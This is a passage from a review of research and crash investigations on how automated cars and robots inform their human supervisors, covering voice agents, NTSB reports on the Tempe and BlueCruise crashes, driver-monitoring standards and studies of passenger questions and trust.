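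At the start of the sixth lap, a voice agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 talked with 25 participants for two minutes. It asked what they could see and whether they had noticed any wildlife. The other 15 heard nothing. Participants rated their sleepiness from 1 to 9 before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh.

People who talked with the agent became sleepier during the early laps and significantly less sleepy after the conversation. Those who heard nothing were significantly sleepier at the end of the drive than at the start. The two groups differed significantly only at the last rating (p = 0.028). Video also showed fewer restless movements during and after the conversation, although some yawning and slow blinking continued.

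The last rating came only about a minute after the agent stopped talking, so the benefit may have been brief. Cockram and colleagues don't report how well participants handled the takeover request in the final lap, which would have tested whether the agent had made them readier to drive. They describe an earlier study by Mahajan and others in which drivers were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully if a simple voice agent had been talking to them.

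It isn't clear that asking about the surroundings mattered, because no group had an unrelated conversation, which might have woken people up just as well. Several participants said the questions made them look at the road again, and some scanned more when the agent prompted them. However, as Feng warns, a glance made on request is weak evidence of understanding.

The agent spoke at a fixed place on the track, whether or not the driver was sleepy. Some drivers said it made focusing on the road harder, and this complaint was more common among those who hadn't become sleepier. This is a good reason to estimate a driver's sleepiness before starting a conversation. One participant reached for the steering wheel when the voice began, then relaxed on realising it wasn't a takeover request. If a car uses the same voice for small talk and urgent requests, a driver could also mistake an urgent request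 for small talk.

### What a conversation demands of the driver

Talking takes attention that a driver may need for the road. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) measured this demand in 32 drivers who used Gemini Live, Google's conversational agent, on public roads. Two of the five authors worked for Google, which had an interest in the result, and the other three worked for the consulting firm Exponent.

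Each driver did five tasks: a single exchange with Gemini Live, a longer conversation with it, a hands-free phone call, following directions on a navigation display, and a demanding memory exercise. The researchers tracked the drivers' eyes, collected workload ratings and used a detection response task, in which slower or missed responses to a simple signal indicate a higher mental load.

Both kinds of exchange with Gemini Live produced about the same load as the phone call, more than following directions and less than the memory exercise. The load did not increase as the conversation went on. In every task, the average glance away from the road lasted well under two seconds, the limit in guidelines from the US regulator NHTSA. Monk and colleagues conclude that the results support the safe use of such agents in cars.

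How reassuring this is depends on the safety of the benchmark, a phone call. Monk and colleagues cite studies of everyday driving that found no higher crash risk during hands-free calls, perhaps because drivers slow down or stop talking when the road gets difficult. In controlled experiments, however, conversation slows reactions to hazards. Drivers supervising automation may also compensate less, since the car controls the speed.

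The two-second limit also doesn't cover how long drivers look at the road between glances. Drivers in this study looked at the road for longer between their brief glances at the device, which is reassuring. But before a fatal crash in San Antonio, described below, the driver made a series of glances that each met the limit and spent almost no time looking at the road between them.

### Tempe: an alert at the last moment

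On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and some details of the last 1.5 seconds come from the news article *Blind Spot*.

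| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone | None |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down | None |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times and fails to predict her path | Looking down | None |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her as a stationary obstacle | Looking down | None |
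| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later | None |
| About 0.2 | Is slowing gradually | Looking at the road | Signals that the car is slowing |
| 0.02 | – | Begins to steer left | – |

The system detected something in time but misinterpreted it. According to *Blind Spot*, the software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified the pedestrian, so it didn't register that she was moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that Uber hadn't programmed the system to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. In terms of Endsley's levels, the car had a form of perception without comprehension or projection.

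By the time the system identified the emergency, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the collision. Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that would only reduce the force of an impact, and relied on the operator to act instead. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

The operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside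 a crosswalk.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better detection could have prevented the death without any message to the operator.

### San Antonio: a driver who kept glancing up

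The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that involved Ford's BlueCruise. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to watch the road. A camera on the steering column monitors the driver's gaze. In these cars, the system alerted drivers who looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

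On 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

| Seconds before impact | The system | The driver | Message to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | No record of what it detected ahead | Has looked away for at least 5 seconds | Visual alert and chime to look at the road |
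| About 12 | No record | Could see the Honda if he looked | None |
| 8 | No record | Has again looked away for at least 5 seconds | Second visual alert and chime |
| 5 to 0 | Does not request emergency braking; rates the driver as attentive | Looks at the screen for 4 seconds in total and the road for 1 | None |

In those last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. None of his glances at the screen reached NHTSA's two-second limit, and even the shortest glance at the road was long enough to restart Ford's count. The monitoring system therefore classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. The driver told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

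Such short glances are even less useful when drivers don't expect a hazard. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people could detect obvious hazards in less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one. When only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, people with brief views missed 57% of them. On an almost empty motorway at night, a driver has little reason to expect a stopped car.

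The driver probably didn't know that Ford had designed BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed, not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph. Ford did this because signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles to the sensors, and braking suddenly for a false alarm is also dangerous. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control wasn't a collision-avoidance system, but it didn't mention this limit.

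The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's distraction, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. It listed the Honda's position and the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as contributing factors. It couldn't establish why the Honda had stopped, but the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit.

### Philadelphia: eyes forward, probably on a phone

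Eight days later, just after three in the morning, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped car in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one, killing two people. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. This time, the BlueCruise computer had saved the last two seconds of data.

| Seconds before impact | The system | The driver | Message to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
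| 26 | No record of what it detected ahead | Has looked away for at least 5 seconds | Visual alert and chime to look at the road |
| 5 to 2 | Rates the driver as attentive | Faces forward, probably looking at a phone | None |
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Detects a moving vehicle, probably one swerving around the stopped cars | Same | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | Detects no vehicle ahead | Same | None |
| 0.4 | Detects a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 | Same | None |
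| 0.2 to 0 | Requests a collision warning | Same | Warning, if the car gave it in time |

The monitoring camera's only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows the driver upright with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver take the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

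The NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. It named impairment and distraction as the probable cause, again with overreliance on the automation. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise. Drivers could use BlueCruise without that feature, and even with it they could set a speed up to 20 mph over the speed limit.

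At 72 mph, the stopped cars would have been visible for about five seconds, or less if the swerving vehicle blocked the view. At the posted limit, the driver would have had nearly eight seconds. The NTSB also thinks the car's collision systems would have been more likely to help at the lower speed.

### Could a better message have prevented these crashes?

The three crashes combined several kinds of failure.

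| | Tempe | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Misclassified the pedestrian and didn't predict her path | Didn't identify the Honda as a hazard | Detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact |
| **Communication** | Alert about 0.2 seconds before impact | No warning about the Honda; manual omitted the 65 mph limit | Collision warning too late to help |
| **Driver attention** | Watching a show on a phone | Looking at the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
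| **Company decisions** | One operator, rarely checked; Volvo's safety systems off | Very short glances restarted the distraction count | Monitoring missed the phone; system allowed speeding |

Most of the communication failures happened because the car hadn't identified the hazard and so couldn't warn its driver about it. The Tempe system was the only one that had several seconds of potentially useful information. If it had alerted the operator as soon as it identified the emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds to respond. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance away and 2 seconds after a longer one.

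An alert about an unidentified object 5.6 seconds before impact would have given the operator enough time to respond, but the crash report can't show whether she would have heeded it. If the software often had trouble classifying harmless objects, similar alerts might have sounded throughout her shift, and she might have learned to ignore them.

In San Antonio, the driver received an alert eight seconds before the crash but still didn't see the Honda. The alert indicated where to look but couldn't identify the hazard. The car gave no further alerts, so he had presumably looked up at least briefly before returning to the screen. A windscreen display that marked every detected vehicle could have shown him that the system had missed the Honda, but only if he looked through the windscreen for long enough.

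Telling drivers in advance that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed would at least fill a gap in their knowledge. But the NTSB doubts that instructions and warnings do much to keep drivers engaged, and prefers designs that require their involvement. One example is steering shared between the driver and the system, which research suggests keeps drivers more engaged than precise automatic lane-keeping.

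Crash investigations also leave out the drives on which a distracted driver happened not to crash. Researchers would need to compare crash rates with and without a message to find out how much it reduces the risk, but the US data are too incomplete for that. Manufacturers must report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems, but only if they know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB. By the end of 2025, Tesla accounted for about 85% of all reported incidents, largely because its cars send crash data to the company automatically.

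### What cars, rules and ratings now require

According to Newsday, no fully autonomous car was on sale to the US public in March 2026, so people who buy a car with these features still have to drive or supervise it. The car's messages are mostly about the driver's role. The Fords in these crashes showed one symbol for hands-free driving and another for driving with hands on the wheel. If a driver ignored the first alerts to look at the road, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration or similar touch signal, and finally braked.

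These messages don't always give people the right idea of what the car can do. The NTSB cites a survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, in which the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving while behind the wheel.

Europe has gone further than the United States in regulating how cars monitor drivers. Since 2024, the European Union has required new models to have systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, and it scheduled the rule to cover all new vehicles from July 2026. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, sets more detailed conditions for its top ratings. The Fords in the two crashes would not have met several of those conditions.

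| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not counted | Count once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated glances |
| Phone held near the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detection required |

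Under the three-second condition, the San Antonio driver's last alert would have come at least two seconds earlier. The rule on repeated glances might also have produced another alert as he looked back and forth, but the available record doesn't show every glance between the two alerts, and a single two-second look at the road would have restarted the count.

The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its report in March 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, rates these safeguards, partly by checking whether a system detects a driver holding a phone-shaped object. Both the institute and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated glances and distinguishes looking at the road from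 looking at a phone, and asked Ford to make the same changes.

Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously and pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reported. That is a limited defence, since the NTSB's main criticisms are of the design. NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending at the time, according to Reuters reporter Shepardson.

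The main forthcoming US rule concerns detection and braking. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds up to about 90 mph, they must at least brake automatically. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph, as in the San Antonio crash, would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study it cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

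Recording rules affect how much investigators can learn from future crashes. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, which would have covered both alerts in San Antonio. US rules don't require cars to record whether the automation was on, what it had detected or what information it gave the driver.

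## What people say they need to know

In most experiments so far, researchers decided what the system would communicate and then measured the effect. They can also ask people what they want to know. The answers show what people want more reliably than they show what would help them. People can't ask about a hazard they haven't noticed, and they may want information that makes no difference to what they do.

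### The questions passengers ask

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) collected people's questions for a self-driving car. They asked seventeen licensed drivers to watch six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen and imagine that they were passengers in a fully self-driving car. Two of the drives were uneventful, two ended in a near-crash and two in a crash. After each video, participants typed as many questions as they liked, and a researcher posing as the car answered from written records of the drive.

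They asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups.

| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To rebuild their trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Can you normally see what the road signs say?" |
| To check their own idea of what had happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
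| To challenge a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" |
| To know about the surroundings and the car's condition | 15.5% | "Did you see the other car try to merge?" |

The last example is a question about common ground, and a display of detected vehicles could answer it before anyone asked. Many of the questions about what the car can do don't need answering during the drive, because people could learn the answers before setting off.

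The shares would probably look different on an ordinary ride. Four of the six videos showed a crash or near-crash, and participants had few questions, if any, about the other two. The videos also came from a study of human drivers, so people were often questioning human mistakes. One explanation in a follow-up experiment, written as if from the car, said it had got too close to the vehicle ahead because its attention was on communication, which was presumably the human driver's lapse. A real self-driving car would make different mistakes and might prompt different questions.

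### Whether answers improve understanding

In the follow-up, Molaei and colleagues tested whether answering people's questions improved their understanding. Eighty-three people watched six videos of crashes and near-crashes. After each video, one group received no explanation, a second read a ready-made description of what had happened, a third could ask questions, and a fourth read the description and could then ask questions. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, generated the answers from records of each drive. Everyone then took a multiple-choice quiz about the drive.

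The ready-made description helped, but the chance to ask questions made no detectable difference. The median score was about 65 in both groups that read the description, 58 in the group that could only ask questions, and 57 in the group that received nothing. Each group with the description did significantly better than each group without it. According to the paper's summary, "interactive text-based explanations" improved understanding, but the description helped just as much when people could not ask questions.

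People who could only ask questions typically asked about three per video, and only 42% of their questions were about what had happened in it. They may not have known what they had missed. Any system that waits for people to ask has this drawback, which is a reason to offer some information unprompted. People also didn't always absorb correct answers. About 95% of the model's answers about the drives were right, but this group got only 60% of the related quiz questions right.

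But the comparison favours the description because the researchers based the quiz on the same records. The description included details such as whether an airbag had gone off, so people could score well by remembering the text without understanding the traffic any better. They also read it after the incident, when they had nothing left to decide. The result therefore doesn't show that a description would make passengers more aware during a ride, or make anyone safer.

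A second quiz tested general knowledge of self-driving cars. The group that had the description and could ask questions had a median score of 68, compared with 64 in the other three groups, but the difference could be due to chance. The model had correctly answered only about 50 to 60% of the questions that weren't about the drive. Current models would do much better, but a confident wrong answer about what a car can do could still mislead a supervising driver.

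Every participant also answered that self-driving cars can't recognise a vehicle stopped in front of them, which the researchers marked as wrong. The answer was understandable after six videos of crashes and near-crashes, and it would have been a safe assumption for a driver using BlueCruise at motorway speed.

### Which opinions go with trust

People also differ in how much they trust self-driving cars before they ride in one. In *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,457 people aged 18 to 35 to find out which personal factors predict this trust. Most were connected with a large US university, their average age was just under 21, and 74% were women. The questions covered personality, cultural values, driving style, experience with technology, and specific hopes and fears about self-driving cars. Ten further questions measured trust, and the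 researchers split people into high-trust and low-trust groups around the middle score.

They then trained several machine-learning models to predict each person's group from 130 of the other measures, and tested the models on people left out of the training data. The best model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
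|---|---|
| All 130 measures | 85.8% |
| Only views of risk and benefit | 84.6% |
| Everything except views of risk and benefit | 73.8% |

These figures are the average of the accuracy for the two groups, so guessing would score 50%. Removing people's views of risk and benefit reduced accuracy by 12 percentage points, while removing everything else reduced it by 1.2.

The strongest predictor was a person's overall view of the risks compared with the benefits. The next strongest were the beliefs that self-driving cars reduce accidents, would be easy to use and would make driving more fun, followed by concern about giving up control. Fear of not understanding the car's decisions ranked sixth. Trust in technology companies, carmakers and government also helped, and having already ridden in a self-driving car ranked twentieth. Personality, self-esteem and driving style contributed little, which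 casts some doubt on the joint-action framework's inclusion of personality among the traits that should shape a car's messages.

The high accuracy is less impressive because the model was partly predicting an attitude from the same attitude. Someone who says that the benefits of self-driving cars outweigh the risks has nearly answered one of the ten trust questions, whether using one "would be a good idea". The 73.8% figure better shows how well the rest of a person's background and outlook can predict trust, though that model also used closely related opinions, such as whether self-driving cars are feasible.

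### From traits to messages

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that a car could match its explanations to a passenger's "trait profile". In the dissertation that includes this survey, Kaufman objects that most research treats all people and situations alike, and suggests a grandmother may need different information than her 16-year-old grandson does. That is plausible, but the survey included nobody over 35 and didn't show participants any messages, so it can't establish whether people with high and low trust need different information, or whether tailored messages would help either group.

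With 73.8% accuracy, the model would also be a poor basis for choosing messages. If half of a car's passengers had high trust and half had low trust, the model would put about 26 in every 100 in the wrong group, even with their answers to a long questionnaire. Asking passengers whether they trust the car would be simpler. Hamid and colleagues found that people with less initial trust were less favourable to a car that often kept silent, which is some evidence that the answer would be useful. But messages that raise trust don't necessarily improve understanding. Kaufman and colleagues warn that companies could use findings like theirs to win trust through marketing without making their cars safer.

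A trait that doesn't predict trust may still affect what a person needs to know. Eyesight is one example, since a sighted passenger can look out of the window to see where the car is. In *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026), blind and visually impaired participants rated a car's spoken information as significantly less reasonable than sighted participants did. One blind participant wanted "a lot more info", including the car's pace and how much of the journey it had completed. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how necessary they found the information or whether they would use it.

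People with impaired sight also differed in what they wanted to hear. One participant liked the design but wanted to be able to turn off "the sightseeing stuff". In the interviews for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), one blind or low-vision passenger wanted the car to announce its turns and motorway exits, while another thought people wouldn't want some information "running all the time". So even impaired sight, which clearly affects what people can perceive, doesn't reliably predict how much a particular person wants to hear. Letting passengers adjust the amount themselves would avoid having to guess.

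One sighted participant in the 2026 study had another objection to announcements. A late one could suggest that the car had missed a pedestrian. Announcing more events can reassure people only if the announcements are prompt as well as accurate.

### Awareness needs that change during a task

What a person needs to know can also change from one minute to the next. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), Senaratne, Tian and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked with robots repeatedly, for an hour and a half each. The interviewees' work included search and rescue exercises, apple picking, mine inspection, aircraft manufacturing and surgical training. Fourteen worked in robotics research or engineering, and the other two were a medical practitioner and an artist.

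The researchers compare the awareness a person has at a given moment with the awareness the task requires. They draw the requirement as a band rather than a line, because learning something slightly early or late may do no harm. Fourteen interviewees said they need to know more when a task is difficult or critical, nine when a robot is in danger or could hurt someone, and eight when they supervise more robots. People need to know less as they learn what to expect.

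More capable robots usually require less attention, but two interviewees who had worked with a robot that could change its own level of autonomy sometimes found that this gave them more to keep track of. They had to notice each change, judge whether it was sensible, and sometimes switch back and forth to regain control. A car that changes its own messages could burden its driver similarly if the driver has to work out what each change means.

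All 16 interviewees agreed that the awareness they need varies. This is weak evidence by itself, because the interviewers had explained the concept and asked how the need varies. The interviewees' accounts of what went wrong are more informative. Senaratne and colleagues sorted these accounts into five kinds of gap between the awareness people had and the awareness they needed.

| Gap | Typical consequence | Interviewees who described it | Example |
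|---|---|---|---|
| **Latency:** learning something too late | Delayed action | 11 | Taking over late after a drone lost track of its position |
| **Loss:** never learning it | Missed action | 9 | Watching one robot for too long while another entered a concrete ditch |
| **Inaccuracy:** believing something false | Faulty or unnecessary action | 11 for faulty actions, 5 for unnecessary ones | Forcing a slow robot up a rocky slope, where it rolled over |
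| **Incompleteness:** knowing only part of it | Confusion | 8 | Not knowing why a drone flew backwards until after the run |
| **Excess:** knowing more than necessary | Overload and fatigue | No specific examples | – |

These numbers don't show how common each gap is. Four interviewees had worked on the same search and rescue system, and all four are sources for the story about the overturned robot, so they may be describing a single incident. People also can't report what they never found out, which is a limitation of self-ratings of awareness too.

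The lack of examples of excess awareness matters because one argument for adaptive communication is that people can know more than is good for them. CSIRO's *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), a summary from the Australian research agency behind the study, lists overload among the consequences and describes all the findings as grounded in the interviewees' experience. The interviewees agreed that nobody needs detailed knowledge of every robot, and some complained about cluttered screens and too many alerts, but none described a mission that went wrong because they knew too much. Senaratne and colleagues suggest that people may have trouble recognising when they know too much.

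### Closing the gap from either side

Ten of the 16 interviewees regularly scanned their screens, or looked back and forth between the screen and the robot, to keep track of the whole situation. This takes effort because operators have to remember to look away from whatever they are concentrating on. Eleven used systems with audio alerts for events such as a failed task or a low battery. Some warned that operators start to ignore alerts when there are too many, and one wanted no alert for things the operator had already noticed.

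Operators can also reduce what they need to know. Six interviewees slowed a robot down, or stopped one robot or task to deal with another. The artist once ran a robot at a quarter of its speed after realising that they didn't know enough about what was happening. Slowing or stopping makes the work take longer, but the system doesn't have to send a message or estimate what the person knows.

Eleven interviewees wanted future robots to predict when they would need help and alert the operator. Nine wanted to be able to ask a robot for its reasons, although two pointed out that a long explanation could use up the time needed to prevent a failure. Nine suggested tracking the operator's attention so that the system could, for example, alert someone who had been watching one robot for too long. The study didn't test any of these ideas, and most came from people who knew how robots work, so other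 users, such as apple growers or nurses, might want something else.

The interviewees also saw problems with adapting to an operator's state. Some suggested that a robot should take on more work when its operator is stressed or overloaded. But one pointed out that the operator may be overloaded because the robot "has gone haywire", in which case it should not take on more.
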